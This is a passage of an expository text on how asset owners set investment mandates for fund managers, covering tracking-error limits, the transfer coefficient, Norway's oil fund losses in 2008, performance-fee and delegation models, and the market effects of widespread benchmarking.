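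Norway's oil fund shows some sign of the tilt Roll described. *Norwegian Government Pension Fund* (Fereday, Cherrington and Walsh, 2009), an evaluation by the consultancy Mercer for the finance ministry, found that the fund's share portfolio leaned towards high-beta companies throughout 2008, and more strongly in 2006. The fund also tended to beat its benchmark in rising markets and trail it in falling ones, although Mercer observed this pattern without testing it statistically. The manager may have had other reasons for the tilt, since it also favoured smaller companies, which often have high betas.

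### How much of a manager's skill reaches the portfolio

The ratio used earlier to test for skill, average outperformance divided by tracking error, is called the information ratio. An asset owner can use it to estimate how much outperformance to expect under a given limit. A manager with an information ratio of 0.5 who uses the whole of a 4% limit should beat the benchmark by 2 percentage points a year on average.

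Richard Grinold, a quantitative researcher, showed in 1989 that the highest information ratio a manager can expect is the information coefficient times the square root of breadth. The information coefficient is the correlation between the manager's forecasts and the returns that follow, and breadth is the number of independent forecasts a year. A correlation of 0.05 is barely better than guessing, but a manager who makes 100 independent forecasts a year with it could expect an information ratio of at most 0.05 × √100, or 0.5.

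This assumes that the manager is free to act on every forecast. Roger Clarke, Harindra de Silva and Steven Thorley added a term for guidelines that get in the way:

information ratio = transfer coefficient × information coefficient × √breadth

The transfer coefficient is the correlation between a manager's active weights and forecasts, and it is 1 for a manager without constraints. *The cost of constraint* (Capon, 2002) reported other researchers' results shortly before their publication. Limiting turnover to 50% of the portfolio a year gave a coefficient of 0.73. Also banning short sales and requiring the same mix of large and small companies as the benchmark lowered it to 0.3. Strategies that may sell short typically reach 0.7 or 0.8.

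The ban on short sales matters because most companies make up a tiny part of an index. If a company is 0.1% of the benchmark, a long-only manager can go only 0.1 percentage points underweight, however far they expect the shares to fall, but can go much further overweight. Clarke and his co-authors found that the transfer coefficient of a long-only portfolio usually falls as its tracking error rises, because the manager has already cut holdings to zero in more companies. An asset owner that doubles the tracking-error limit but keeps the ban should therefore expect less than double the outperformance.

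A coefficient of 0.3 reduces the manager's information ratio from 0.5 to 0.15. With a 4% tracking error, expected outperformance falls from 2 points a year to 0.6. By the test used earlier, establishing skill would take 178 years instead of 16. Clarke's group calculated that success in forecasting would explain only 9% of the variation in such a manager's relative performance, which is the square of the coefficient. Most of the rest is noise from positions that the guidelines forced on the manager.

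Two of the three researchers ran an investment firm, and managers generally prefer looser guidelines. Their formula also assumes that the manager is skilled. Capon notes that a high transfer coefficient does more harm than good when the manager's forecasts are faulty, and that the asset owner usually cannot tell whether it has hired such a manager.

### Forecast and realised tracking error

A limit on forecast tracking error applies to an estimate, and realised tracking error, calculated from later returns, can be much higher. IPE put the usual underestimate at 30% to 50% even in normal markets, so a forecast of 4% could mean an actual figure of 5.7% to 8%. The errors were worse in 1997 and 1998, when the Asian financial crisis struck and the models were based on five years of low and falling volatility.

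Part of the gap arises because the formula treats the active weights as fixed, whereas price changes and trades alter them unpredictably over the year. Hwang and Satchell, in *Tracking Error*, show that this alone makes realised tracking error higher than the forecast, and warn that performance fees based on the realised figure put managers at a disadvantage.

Risk models can also be slow to react. *Principles for Risk Management in Norges Bank Investment Management* requires NBIM, which manages the Norwegian fund, to calculate the figure it reports to the ministry from three years of weekly prices, all weighted equally. If volatility doubles and stays there for a quarter, only 13 of the 156 weeks in the sample are turbulent. The forecast for the ten-point position in the first example then rises from 2.24% to just 2.50%, when the true figure is 4.47%. A model that gave more weight to recent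 weeks would reflect the change sooner, but it would also force more trades. The choice of model therefore determines how quickly a manager must respond to a crisis, even when the mandate's limit is the same.

Building a portfolio to minimise forecast tracking error makes the forecast less accurate, because the optimiser favours holdings whose risk the model happens to underestimate. De Nard and colleagues tested this on US stocks from 1983 to 2022. When they tracked a 1,000-stock index with 800 of its members, forecasts from the plain historical covariance matrix averaged 39% of the realised tracking error. More sophisticated estimates raised this to 82%. The plain matrix underestimated tracking error less for portfolios built with other methods, so an asset owner will probably get a more accurate forecast from a risk model that the manager did not use to choose the holdings.

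De Nard and colleagues also built portfolios to keep within limits of 1%, 5% or 10%. Realised tracking error was within the limit in 58% to 80% of months, depending on the limit, the risk model and the number of stocks. Some misses are unavoidable because a month has only about 21 daily returns. Even with a perfect forecast, a manager running exactly at the limit would exceed it in nearly half of all months. Over the full 40 years, the portfolios with a 5% limit had tracking errors between 4.6% and 5.3%. A good model can thus keep a manager near the limit on average, but an asset owner cannot treat the limit as a ceiling for any one month. Managers who must not exceed it often aim lower to leave a margin.

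### Norway's oil fund in 2008

Norway's fund entered the financial crisis with a 1.5% limit on forecast tracking error. According to Fereday and colleagues, it lost 23.39% in 2008 while its benchmark lost 19.93%, a shortfall of 3.46 percentage points. If tracking error had been at the limit and returns normally distributed, a shortfall at least that large would be expected in about one year in a hundred.

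Most of the underperformance came from bonds. The fund's shares trailed their benchmark by 1.20 points, but its bonds lost 0.67% in a year when the bond benchmark gained 6.07%. NBIM's *Quarterly Report Government Pension Fund* (2008) traces the bond losses of the third quarter mainly to US mortgage bonds, bonds issued by European financial institutions and inflation-linked bonds. The fund had bought most of them before the crisis began in 2007, and by late 2008 they were hard to sell. A manager who holds bonds like these may be unable to reduce a rising tracking error.

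NBIM's *2008 annual report* adds that positions in the bond market proved less independent than the manager had assumed. The formula shows how much this mistake can understate risk. Suppose a manager has 25 positions, each with a tracking error of 0.3%. If they are independent, the total is 0.3% × √25, or 1.5%, which is the Norwegian limit. If every pair has a correlation of only 0.2, the total is 3.6%, more than twice as much, even though each position's own tracking error is unchanged.

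NBIM's *Poor results changes in investment strategy implementation* acknowledges that the shortfall wiped out the outperformance of the previous ten years. NBIM argued that it had realised few of the bond losses and that a fund with such a long horizon could wait for prices to recover. This argument has some merit, because a temporary fall in market price affects tracking error as much as a permanent loss does, and the fund had not borrowed to invest. But a long horizon does not excuse NBIM for misjudging how independent its positions were.

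### What the measure leaves out

When the ministry cut the limit to 1% after the crisis, it also told NBIM to set supplementary limits for risks that forecast tracking error does not capture, as Institutional Investor's *Norway revises PF management mandate* reported. Such limits remain in force, and Norges Bank Investment Management publishes them with the main one, alongside the fund's position, which on 30 June 2026 was well within all of these:

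| Limit | Position | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tracking error of at most 1.25 points | 0.3 | Ordinary variation around the benchmark |
| Expected shortfall of at most 3.75% | 0.9% | Rare large losses |
| At least 60% of the share portfolio identical to the benchmark | 88.3% | Errors in the risk model |
| At least 7.5% of the fund in the treasury bonds of five large countries | 10.5% | Being unable to sell |
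| Leverage of at most 5% | 0.4% | Borrowing |

Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1%. The 0.9% figure evidently refers to losses relative to the benchmark, because a fund with 72% in shares could lose far more than that in total. Expected shortfall addresses a weakness of tracking error, which is a standard deviation and so does not distinguish frequent small differences from rare large losses. The earlier strategy with a one in twenty chance each year of losing 30% has a true tracking error of 6.8%, but a model fitted to three years without such a loss would forecast about zero. Expected shortfall estimated from the same history has the same problem, which is why NBIM also runs stress tests on hypothetical events.

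Something similar happened to US bond managers in 1994. According to Capon, many of them were barred from buying high-yield bonds and had instead bought AAA-rated structured notes whose payments depended on interest rates. Short-term rates had stayed near 3% throughout 1993, so recent prices would have shown little of the risk. When the Federal Reserve raised rates in February 1994, funds that had complied with their constraints lost heavily.

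Assets that rarely trade cause a different problem. If an appraiser revalues a building once a quarter, its recorded price moves less than its real value, and a model that uses recorded prices uncorrected will underestimate tracking error. A modeller can correct for this only by making assumptions, which can change the result substantially. Of the two estimates of CalPERS's active risk, one is nearly twice the other. NBIM's rules require limits on instruments that its systems cannot model properly. The overlap requirement avoids the problem because it needs no risk model.

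Alankar and colleagues would make tracking error a secondary limit. They argue that a board should first decide the largest drawdown (fall from a previous peak) it could bear, and derive the benchmark and tracking-error limit from that. Active risk could then rise when expected rewards are high and fall as the fund nears its maximum loss. In their simulations on US data, a fund run this way grew about two percentage points a year faster for the same drawdown. They work for Janus Henderson, an asset manager that sells such strategies. They acknowledge that return per unit of volatility hardly improved. The gain came largely from holding more shares most of the time.

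A drawdown limit at least distinguishes a manager who adds risk from one who removes it, and it is closer to what most boards worry about. But it works only if the manager can sell as losses grow, and in 2008 NBIM could not sell many of the bonds that were causing its losses.

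## Why can performance fees not replace limits?

Performance fees cannot replace limits because they need limits on trading to work. A manager who can trade freely can cancel out the incentive in the fee, so a larger share of the gains does not lead to more research. An asset owner might prefer to rely on the fee and the manager's self-interest alone, because limits are imprecise and stop skilled managers from acting on some of their forecasts.

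### How a manager cancels a performance fee

Suppose a manager earns a fixed fee F plus a share k of the gain on a position of x pounds. After some research, the manager expects a return of m on each pound, with variance v. The manager also dislikes risk. The number a, called absolute risk aversion, measures how strongly, and for now it stays the same however rich the manager is. If returns are normally distributed, the pay is worth this much to the manager:

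value = F + kxm − ½ak²x²v

The second term is the expected performance pay, and the third is a deduction for its risk. The deduction grows with the square of the position, so at some size a larger position stops being worthwhile. That size is:

x = m ÷ (akv)

A manager with twice the share therefore takes half the position. The manager's own exposure, kx, equals m ÷ (av), which does not depend on the share k.

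For example, let the expected return be 4%, the volatility 20% and 1/a £1 million.

| Manager's share | Position | Manager's own exposure | Manager's expected performance pay | Owner's expected gain after that pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | £100m | £1m | £40,000 | £3.96m |
| 2% | £50m | £1m | £40,000 | £1.96m |
| 4% | £25m | £1m | £40,000 | £0.96m |

The manager's average pay and its risk are the same in every row. An owner who raises the manager's share from 1% to 2% halves both the expected gain and the risk, so the share controls the size of the position rather than how hard the manager works.

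Research benefits the manager through better forecasts. When the manager takes the best position, the value formula becomes F + m² ÷ (2av), which does not contain k either. A good forecast is therefore worth the same to the manager at any share, so the manager does the same amount of research. *Portfolio delegation under short-selling constraints* (Gómez and Sharma, 2003) shows this in a model where the manager chooses effort e, which removes a fraction e ÷ (1 + e) of the variance of the return. The manager stops adding effort when its marginal cost reaches 1 ÷ [2(1 + e)], a condition that contains neither part of the fee.

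The manager also does too little research, because the manager puts in all the effort and ignores the owner's benefit. If the owner is as risk-averse as the manager, Gómez and Sharma's equations imply that, at one of their settings for risk tolerance, the manager's research removes 50% of the variance. An owner who could observe the manager's effort and pay for it directly would want the research to remove 61%.

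Stoughton (1993), in *Moral Hazard and the Portfolio Management Problem*, had already found a serious lack of effort under linear contracts, in which pay changes in proportion to the gain. He proposed quadratic contracts, in which pay also depends on the square of a result. Dybvig and colleagues accept that quadratic contracts give some incentive but object that they share risk badly. They also reject his argument that these contracts become nearly ideal as the owner's risk aversion approaches zero. His measure of the owner's satisfaction becomes almost flat as that happens, so even a large loss of money barely lowers it. Gómez and Sharma compared linear and quadratic contracts for a manager with trading limits and found that quadratic contracts did better only for some parameter values.

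### Adding a benchmark

An owner could instead pay the manager only for beating a benchmark. Suppose the benchmark contains £30 million of the same asset, and the manager earns the share k of the gain on the difference, x − £30 million. The manager then chooses the old position plus £30 million, for a total of £130 million at a 1% share and £80 million at 2%. The manager's pay is the same as before, so the incentive to do research has not changed, but the owner has another £30 million at risk for reasons unrelated to the manager's forecast.

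Admati and Pfleiderer (1997), in *Does It All Add Up?*, concluded that benchmarks do not help motivate managers to work harder, and that the usual kinds generally lead to the wrong portfolio for the investor. Buell (1996), writing for Stanford's business school, where both economists worked, reported that this distortion could destroy 20% to 50% of the value of the manager's information. Admati and Pfleiderer preferred to give the manager a share of the whole portfolio, which they compared to making a builder construct two identical houses and live in one.

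These results depend on a linear fee and a manager who can take a position of any size, which requires being able to borrow, sell short and trade without moving prices. The manager must also pay the owner if the performance fee turns negative. Constant absolute risk aversion simplifies the algebra, but managers with other preferences can also adjust their trades to cancel the effect of a bonus for beating a benchmark.

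Few managers have that much freedom. Gómez and Sharma cite evidence that about 70% of US mutual funds rule out short selling and more than 90% rule out borrowing to buy securities. The cancellation result therefore describes what would happen to performance pay if an asset owner removed the limits.

### How a limit restores the incentive

Suppose the owner in the first example caps the position at £60 million. With a 1% share, the manager wants £100 million but can hold only £60 million. With a 2% share, the manager wants only £50 million, so the cap does not bind. If the forecast is strong, with an expected return of 8%, the manager wants twice as much in each case, and the cap binds at both shares.

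| Value of the forecast to the manager | No cap, any share | £60m cap, 1% share | £60m cap, 2% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak forecast (4%) | £20,000 | £16,800 | £20,000 |
| Strong forecast (8%) | £80,000 | £40,800 | £67,200 |
| Gain from having the strong forecast | £60,000 | £24,000 | £47,200 |

The cap stops the manager from enlarging the position to make up for a small share, so a larger share gives the manager more to gain from a good forecast. Gómez and Sharma prove that effort rises with the manager's share under any finite cap on both short and long positions. The effect fades as the cap loosens.

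However, the last row also shows that the cap reduces the gain from research at both shares. Gómez and Sharma find that a manager always exerts less effort under a cap than without one, whatever the share. They take the cap as given and ask how to pay a manager who faces it. Their result is therefore a good reason to use performance pay where limits already exist, but it does not show that an owner should impose limits to get more research.

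A tight limit can greatly increase the best share of the gain to give the manager. In their calculations, an owner with eight times the manager's risk tolerance would give the manager 11% of the gain if the only purpose were sharing risk. With a cap that rules out borrowing, the best share is more than 42%. Both figures are much too high for a real mandate, because a large pension fund can bear far more than eight times as much risk as its managers, but the increase shows how much extra pay it may take to offset a tight limit.

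A cap also makes the manager's effort depend on the choice of benchmark. Agarwal, Gómez and Priestley (2012), in *Management Compensation and Market Timing under Portfolio Constraints*, studied a manager who divides a fund between shares and a riskless bond. If the benchmark contains no shares and the manager may not sell short, bad news about shares is almost useless to the manager. If the benchmark contains more shares, the manager has some to sell on bad news, but has less room to buy on good news if borrowing is not allowed. Effort is highest when the portfolio the manager would hold without private information is in the middle of the permitted range. If the manager can neither borrow nor sell short, that portfolio is half in shares.

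That benchmark may not be the one the owner wants for its own risk, so the owner has to compromise. A long-only share manager has the same trouble acting on bad news about small companies.

### The best contract depends on what the owner can see

Dybvig and colleagues looked for the best contract when both the fee and the limits can be chosen. In their model, effort is the probability that the manager's signal about the market is informative rather than noise. The manager cannot tell which it is. The contract is a menu in which each item combines a permitted investment strategy with a rule for dividing the proceeds. The manager picks an item after seeing the signal.

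In the first-best case, the owner can dictate the manager's effort and use of the signal. The fee then only has to share risk, and the best fee is a fixed proportion of the portfolio, much like the usual percentage of assets.

In the second-best case, the owner cannot see effort but can make sure that the portfolio fits the signal. The best fee now includes a bonus for beating a benchmark:

fee = B × [R_P + h(R_P − R_B)]

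R_P is the value to which £1 in the portfolio grows, R_B is the same for the benchmark, and B and h are constants. The benchmark is the portfolio that an investor without private information would choose. Suppose h is 1 and the benchmark returns 8%. The fee is then 16% above B if the portfolio returns 12%, and exactly B if it returns 4%. The bonus doubles the manager's exposure to the difference between portfolio and benchmark, which makes research more worthwhile.

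A manager who could freely choose the portfolio could cancel this bonus too. Halving every active weight would turn the 12% return into 10%, and the fee would end 12% above B, the same as with the original portfolio and no bonus. The second-best contract therefore works only if the owner controls which portfolio the manager holds for each signal.

In the third-best case, the owner sees neither the effort nor the signal. The manager can claim a weaker signal than the true one and pick a more cautious item from the menu, which cancels part of the extra exposure. Dybvig and colleagues connect this with asset owners' worries about closet indexing. To prevent such misreporting, the best contract pays more for acting on extreme signals. Most of the extra money goes to managers with very favourable signals, because they already expect high pay and a small bonus would not change their behaviour.

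In a numerical example, an owner starts with wealth of 100. The last column gives the wealth the owner would need to be equally well off investing alone, without the manager's information.

| What the owner can see or control | Manager's effort | Equivalent wealth |
|---|---|---|
| Effort and use of the signal (first-best) | 0.69 | 104.2 |
| Use of the signal only (second-best) | 0.50 | 101.5 |
| Neither (third-best) | 0.35 | 100.6 |

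Even with the best possible contract, an owner who can see neither the manager's effort nor how the manager uses information gets only a seventh of the first-best gain. Checking how the manager uses information raises the gain from 0.6 to 1.5. This is a strong argument for monitoring as well as pay and limits, although the exact figures depend on a cost of effort chosen for convenience.

The model assumes that both parties have logarithmic utility, under which risk aversion falls as wealth rises. It also assumes that everyone knows the manager's ability, that the contract covers a single period, and that securities exist to bet on every possible market outcome. With somewhat different risk aversion, the second-best fee is still nearly linear.

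The menu also differs greatly from ordinary guidelines because it specifies a complete strategy for every signal, whereas a mandate might cap each company at 5% of the portfolio. Dybvig and colleagues acknowledge that real restrictions may not be the ones their model predicts. Their result supports restricting the manager's choice, but it does not justify a particular cap. It does offer a reason for the minimum tracking error in some guidelines, which counters the caution that appears in the third-best case.

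### Fund flows can reward gambling

The models so far concern a manager who does too little research or takes too little risk, but a manager who hopes to attract new clients may take too much risk. Suppose a fund has £1 billion and charges 1% a year. If it beats its benchmark by 5 percentage points, it attracts £200 million of new money, but if it trails by 5 points, clients withdraw only £50 million. A bet with an equal chance of either result adds nothing to the fund's expected return, but it raises expected assets by £75 million and the manager's expected fees by £750,000 a year, while the clients bear the risk.

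A performance fee that rewards gains and penalises losses equally does not remove this incentive. Its expected value on the bet is zero, so the average benefit from new money stays at £750,000. But it makes the manager's income more variable, which would deter a cautious manager but perhaps not a bold one.

Basak, Pavlova and Shapiro (2008) proposed a limit instead in *Offsetting the implicit incentives*. As Agarwal and colleagues describe it, the manager loses the contract if the fund falls more than a set amount behind a benchmark. A limit of 3 points would rule out the bet in the example. The limit curbs excessive risk as long as the benchmark is not too risky, because a manager who has to stay close to a risky benchmark must hold a risky portfolio.

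This is a separate reason for limits because it depends on clients rewarding good relative results more than they punish bad ones, not on hidden research. Agarwal and colleagues report that this imbalance is smaller among pension funds than among mutual fund investors. Like a drawdown limit, a limit of this kind works only if the manager can sell in time.

### What symmetric fees can do

A fee that adds and deducts at the same rate is called a symmetric or fulcrum fee. US regulation requires mutual funds that charge performance fees to use this form. Gómez and Sharma cite a 2001 study in which fewer than 2% of US mutual funds used fulcrum fees, though those funds held 10.5% of the assets.

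Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero (2022), in *Carrot and Stick*, defend symmetric fees as a way to correct a portfolio's risk rather than to make the manager work. The manager in their model receives information about the market without effort, but may want a different amount of risk than the owner does. An active fund can then be worse for the owner than an index fund, even though its manager knows more.

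With constant absolute risk aversion, the owner can fix this without a benchmark. In the first table, the owner sets the position by choosing the manager's share, and a suitable share gives the right position for every forecast. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero confirm that the best linear contract in this case contains no benchmark. But the assumption oddly implies that a manager who became ten times richer would still put the same number of pounds at risk.

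The more common assumption in portfolio theory is constant relative risk aversion, under which an investor puts the same fraction of wealth at risk however wealthy they are. A manager who receives 2% of the fund's final value then chooses the same mix of shares and bonds as one who receives 1%. The owner can no longer adjust risk by changing the manager's percentage, but can still do so through a benchmark.

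Suppose the owner of a fund, given the same information as the manager, would want twice as much in shares. After good news, the manager would put 50% of the fund in shares and the owner would want 100%. After bad news, the manager would choose 12.5% and the owner 25%. Suppose also that the manager receives 1% of the fund's final value, plus or minus 1% of the amount by which the fund beats or trails a benchmark that holds only shares.

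| News about shares | Manager without the benchmark | Manager with the benchmark | What the owner would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Bad | 12.5% | 56% | 25% |

The owner had to choose the benchmark without the manager's information, so it helps a great deal after good news but overshoots after bad news. If the two kinds of news are equally likely, the change is worthwhile, because the loss from a wrong position grows with the square of its distance from the right one.

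As in the earlier models, the manager trades to offset the benchmark's effect on their own pay. Here that helps the owner, who gets a different portfolio without compensating the manager for extra risk. In the simulations, the best symmetric contract preserved a substantial part of the value of the manager's information, and 98% or more for some combinations of owner and manager. Hedge-fund fees, which reward gains but do not penalise losses, did worse because the manager cannot fully hedge them.

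These figures look much better than the 20% to 50% loss reported for Admati and Pfleiderer's work, but the settings differ. Admati and Pfleiderer assumed constant absolute risk aversion, which leaves nothing for a benchmark to correct, and criticised the types of benchmark in common use. Sotes-Paladino and Zapatero assume a mismatch and design the benchmark to correct it. They make a good case for symmetric fees when the owner knows how the manager's appetite for risk differs from its own. They do not show that such fees lead managers to do research, and the contract's low cost depends on the manager being free to trade.

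### When the owner cannot use payment at all

Sometimes the owner cannot vary the manager's pay with results. A finance ministry, for instance, is unlikely to offer its central bank a share of the profits. *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World* (2022) traces the standard version of this problem to the economist Bengt Holmström in 1977. In that version, the owner can influence the manager only by limiting which decisions the manager may choose from.

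Suppose the right proportion of a fund to hold in shares is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the manager knows it, and the manager would like to hold b more than that. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the actual proportion and the one it wants. With a cap of c, the manager overshoots by b until the cap binds, and then holds exactly c. The owner's average loss is:

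loss = b²(c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] ÷ 3

The first term comes from the cases where the manager chooses freely, and the rest from those where the cap binds. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is zero at the best cap, c = 1 − b, where b is the manager's bias. At a bias of one half, the cap binds in every case, so the manager has no real discretion. With any larger bias, the owner should fix the proportion at one half.

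The table converts the average losses into typical errors by taking their square roots.

| Manager's bias | Best cap | Typical error with free choice | With the best cap | With a fixed 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 90% | 10.0 | 9.3 | 28.9 |
| 20 points | 80% | 20.0 | 17.1 | 28.9 |
| 40 points | 60% | 40.0 | 27.3 | 28.9 |

If the bias is small, the manager's knowledge is worth far more than the bias costs, and the cap makes little difference. With a bias of 40 points, a manager without a cap does worse than a fixed rule, but a manager with a cap still does slightly better.

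With a bias of 20 points, the cap binds whenever the right proportion is above 60%. In a fifth of all cases the right proportion is above 80%, so both parties would prefer to exceed the cap. The owner may still have set the cap well, because the manager would also ask for an exception when the right proportion was 65% or 75%. The owner could not tell these requests from the justified ones, and granting them all would remove the cap.

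The exact result depends on the uniform distribution, the constant bias and the squared losses. In other cases the best rule may have a gap, so that the manager can hold few shares or many but not an amount in between. *Optimal Defaults, Limited Enforcement and the Regulation of Contracts* (2022) restates a theorem by Alonso and Matouschek that gives a condition under which the manager should have an unbroken range, a single option or no choice. The uniform example meets this condition. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) adds conditions under which two separate ranges are best.

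An owner may not know how likely each situation is. *Random Cap* (2026) finds that an owner who wants the best guaranteed result whatever the probabilities should draw the cap at random. *Delegation without Priors* (2026) finds that when the bias changes with the situation, a random cap remains best only if the disagreement in the lowest state is small enough. A pension board would struggle to defend a limit drawn by lot, so these results are useful mainly as a warning that the simple formula needs a reliable estimate of the probabilities.

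*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) shows that a range is also useless if the agent wants the same thing whatever the facts. A manager who always wanted as many shares as possible would buy up to the cap, and the owner would learn nothing. The owner does better by letting such a manager propose a decision and keeping the right to reject it, much as CalPERS's investment committee does with the largest private equity commitments.

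An owner who delegates several decisions can sometimes give discretion even to a badly biased manager. In *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, an agent with a bias of two thirds is too biased to be given any discretion over two decisions taken separately. But the owner can fix the sum of the two decisions and let the agent choose the difference, because an agent who wants too much of both has no reason to favour one over the other. Asset owners do something similar when they set the total amount in shares and let the manager decide which shares to buy.

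## What do limits cost the asset owner and the market?

An owner who hires a manager for one market gives up the chance to profit from opportunities that manager notices in other markets. He and Xiong (2008), in *Delegated Asset Management, Investment Mandates, and Capital Immobility*, cite a 2010 estimate of this cost by Jame, who found that pension funds' trades in stocks outside the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, did significantly better than their trades in stocks inside it. Jame estimated that tracking-error limits took roughly 0.3 percentage points a year off the performance of the funds' trades. That is nearly a third of the 1 point a year by which the good manager in the earlier example beats its benchmark.

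### Why a narrow mandate can be cheaper

He and Xiong explain why an owner might accept the loss. In their model, a fund company employs a manager whose home market is equally likely to rise or fall by a given percentage. Research improves the manager's forecast of that market. The manager also gets a tip about one other market without effort, and puts the whole fund into the home market, the other market or cash. The company sees the fund's return and the home market's return, but not the manager's effort or positions, so it can base the manager's pay only on those two returns.

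Suppose a manager forecasts the home market correctly 60% of the time without research and 80% with it, and a free tip is right 60% of the time. When the home-market forecast is bad, the manager holds cash under a narrow mandate but can follow a good tip under a broad one. Suppose also that the company pays a bonus when the fund and the home market both rise.

| Chance of earning the bonus | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
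|---|---|---|
| Manager does the research | 40% | 43% |
| Manager does no research | 30% | 36% |
| Gain from doing the research | 10 points | 7 points |

With a broad mandate, a manager who misses a rise at home can still earn the bonus through a lucky tip. An idle manager misses more rises and so benefits more from luck. To reward research as strongly as it would under a narrow mandate, the company would have to make the bonus 43% larger, and it would also pay it more often. The expected cost of the bonus would rise by 54%, before any extra pay the manager wants for the less certain income.

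The broad mandate also has a benefit, because following the tips raises the fund's expected return from 6% to 7% if each market moves by 20% in either direction. He and Xiong prove that a broad mandate always requires higher pay, and that the difference grows with how burdensome the manager finds effort. They therefore expect narrower mandates for less able managers and for markets that are hard to research.

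This argument is weaker for large funds. On a £1 billion account, one percentage point of return is £10 million a year, probably more than the manager's whole fee, so saving on pay would not justify giving it up. If the tips were right only 51% of the time, they would add £1 million, and a narrow mandate could easily be the better choice.

The company can enforce the narrow mandate without seeing the manager's positions. The best contract pays the manager nothing if the fund rises while the home market falls, because the manager must have invested elsewhere to get that result, even though it beats the home market by the widest possible margin. A penalty for returns far above or below the benchmark removes the manager's incentive to invest outside the home market.

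A manager who is free to invest elsewhere can also make bets that usually win. Suppose a third market gains 20% four times out of five and loses 80% the rest of the time, so its average return is zero. A manager who earns a bonus for gains and at worst receives nothing prefers this bet to a tip that is right 60% of the time. The company can discourage the bet by also paying the manager after some honest failures, because the manager would forfeit that pay after an 80% loss. But paying for failure weakens the incentive to do research, so the company has to raise the other bonuses too. He and Xiong conclude that when such bets are easy to find, only exceptionally talented managers are worth giving a broad mandate.

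An asset owner with a separate account has better information than the company in this model, because the custodian reports the holdings. The owner can see which gains came from outside the home market and judge them separately. That weakens the case for a narrow mandate, although a manager can still hide a position by trading between reports or using complicated derivatives.

### Money that stays in the wrong market

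Narrow mandates can also leave too few buyers in a market where prices have collapsed. A manager assigned to another market may recognise the bargain but have no authority to buy it. The owner could move the money, but usually knows less about the market and acts more slowly. Zhiguo He and Wei Xiong call the result capital immobility.

In the crisis of 1998, for example, the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had to sell large bond positions that it had bought with borrowed money, and too little outside capital arrived to absorb the sales. Convertible bonds, which investors can exchange for shares, slumped similarly in 2005 after clients withdrew money from the hedge funds that specialised in them.

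These episodes fit the model but do not test it. Outside investors may also have stayed away because they could not tell whether forced selling or a decline in the bonds' quality had lowered prices. An owner can reduce the delay within its own fund by giving someone authority to move money between markets, as CalPERS has done with its total portfolio approach.

### Splitting the money among specialists

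Hiring specialists has another drawback even if every specialist invests well, because each one sees only part of the owner's portfolio. Suppose an owner divides its money equally between a manager of European shares and a manager of American shares. Each manager chooses between banks and retailers. All four groups of shares have the same expected return and a volatility of 20%. The two groups of bank shares have a correlation of 0.8, and all other pairs of groups are uncorrelated.

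Within each region, banks and retailers look equally good and move independently, so each manager splits the money evenly. The owner's whole portfolio then has a volatility of 11.8%. If both managers held 36% in banks and 64% in retailers, the whole portfolio would have the same expected return and a volatility of 11.3%. Neither manager has a reason to make this change, and the owner cannot change the mix by moving money between them because both hold the same one.

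The owner can solve the problem by giving each manager a benchmark with 36% in banks. A manager with no view on either group would then hold the benchmark, while one with a good forecast could still deviate from it. The benchmark may look odd to someone who knows only one region, because it is meant to improve the owner's whole portfolio.

Van Binsbergen, Brandt and Koijen, in *Optimal Decentralized Investment Management*, study a chief investment officer who divides money among managers of different asset classes. Besides the loss of diversification, they consider managers whose time horizons differ from the officer's and whose risk appetite the officer cannot observe. In their model, these mismatches can be very costly for the officer, and a well-designed benchmark reduces the cost. The benchmark is fixed, so the officer need not revise it when market conditions change.

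Delegation costs an asset owner more when the owner is unsure of its managers' appetite for risk, but a good benchmark is also more valuable then. A bold manager and a cautious one with the same forecasts may hold very different portfolios. Tying their pay to results relative to a benchmark gives them a common starting point that suits the owner.

In *Decentralized Investment Management*, Blake, Timmermann and colleagues studied UK pension funds' move from single managers to specialists between 1984 and 2004, when many funds also came to employ several competing managers in the same asset class. The changes in risk and performance supported some of the theory's predictions. The shift suggests that owners expected the benefits of specialist skill to outweigh the loss of coordination, but it does not prove that they were right.

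### When many owners use the same benchmark

A benchmark that is sensible for each owner can still cause trouble when thousands of owners use it. Kashyap, Kovrijnykh and colleagues (2021) estimate that about $10 trillion was managed against the S&P 500 and another $3.2 trillion against the MSCI All Country World Index, which covers shares in rich and emerging countries.

In the fee models, a manager whose benchmark contained £30 million of an asset bought an additional £30 million of it, regardless of its forecast return. If 1,000 owners write the same contract, their managers together want an additional £30 billion of the asset. Suppose investors expect the asset to be worth £105 in a year. At a price of £100, its expected return is 5%. If the managers' demand raises the price to £102, the expected return falls to 2.9% for everyone who buys it.

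Each owner can ignore this effect because its own £30 million barely moves the price. *Is There Too Much Benchmarking in Asset Management?* (Kashyap and colleagues, 2023) shows that the crowding also makes benchmarks less effective as an incentive in other owners' contracts. A planner who wrote all the contracts together would use less benchmarking and weaker incentives, and managing the assets would also cost less.

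By contrast, in a 2014 version of *Asset Management Contracts and Equilibrium Prices*, by Buffa, Vayanos and Woolley, the contracts that are best for society reward performance more strongly than the ones owners choose for themselves, and distort prices more. Both models imply that benchmarking distorts prices, but they differ on whether owners should weaken the incentives that cause the distortion. Less distortion would not necessarily leave investors better off, because managers might also do less useful research.

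The excess benchmarking in Kashyap's model is a theoretical result, not a measurement. The trillions of dollars behind an index indicate how many investors a distortion could affect, but not how large it is. A single pension fund could not fix the problem by giving up its benchmark, because prices would hardly change and the fund would lose a way to control its manager.

### How limits can support overpriced shares

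In a later version of the same work, Buffa, Vayanos and Woolley (2014) derive risk limits from the owner's fear of hiring a gambler. The manager in their model may be a researcher, who can learn about an asset through effort, or a gambler, who cannot learn and does not mind risk. To make research worthwhile for the researcher, the owner has to pay a high fee when a large position succeeds. The same fee tempts the gambler to take a large position.

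If research is costly enough, no fee can make a manager who gambles without doing research take less risk than the best-informed researcher. The owner therefore restricts both to a smaller position than the researcher's information would justify. This limit protects the owner from an ignorant manager, but it costs the most when a skilled manager has found an exceptional opportunity.

The same limit can make a manager buy shares they consider too expensive. Suppose a company makes up 10% of the benchmark, and a manager who thinks it overpriced holds only 5% of the portfolio in it. The share price then doubles while all other prices stay the same.

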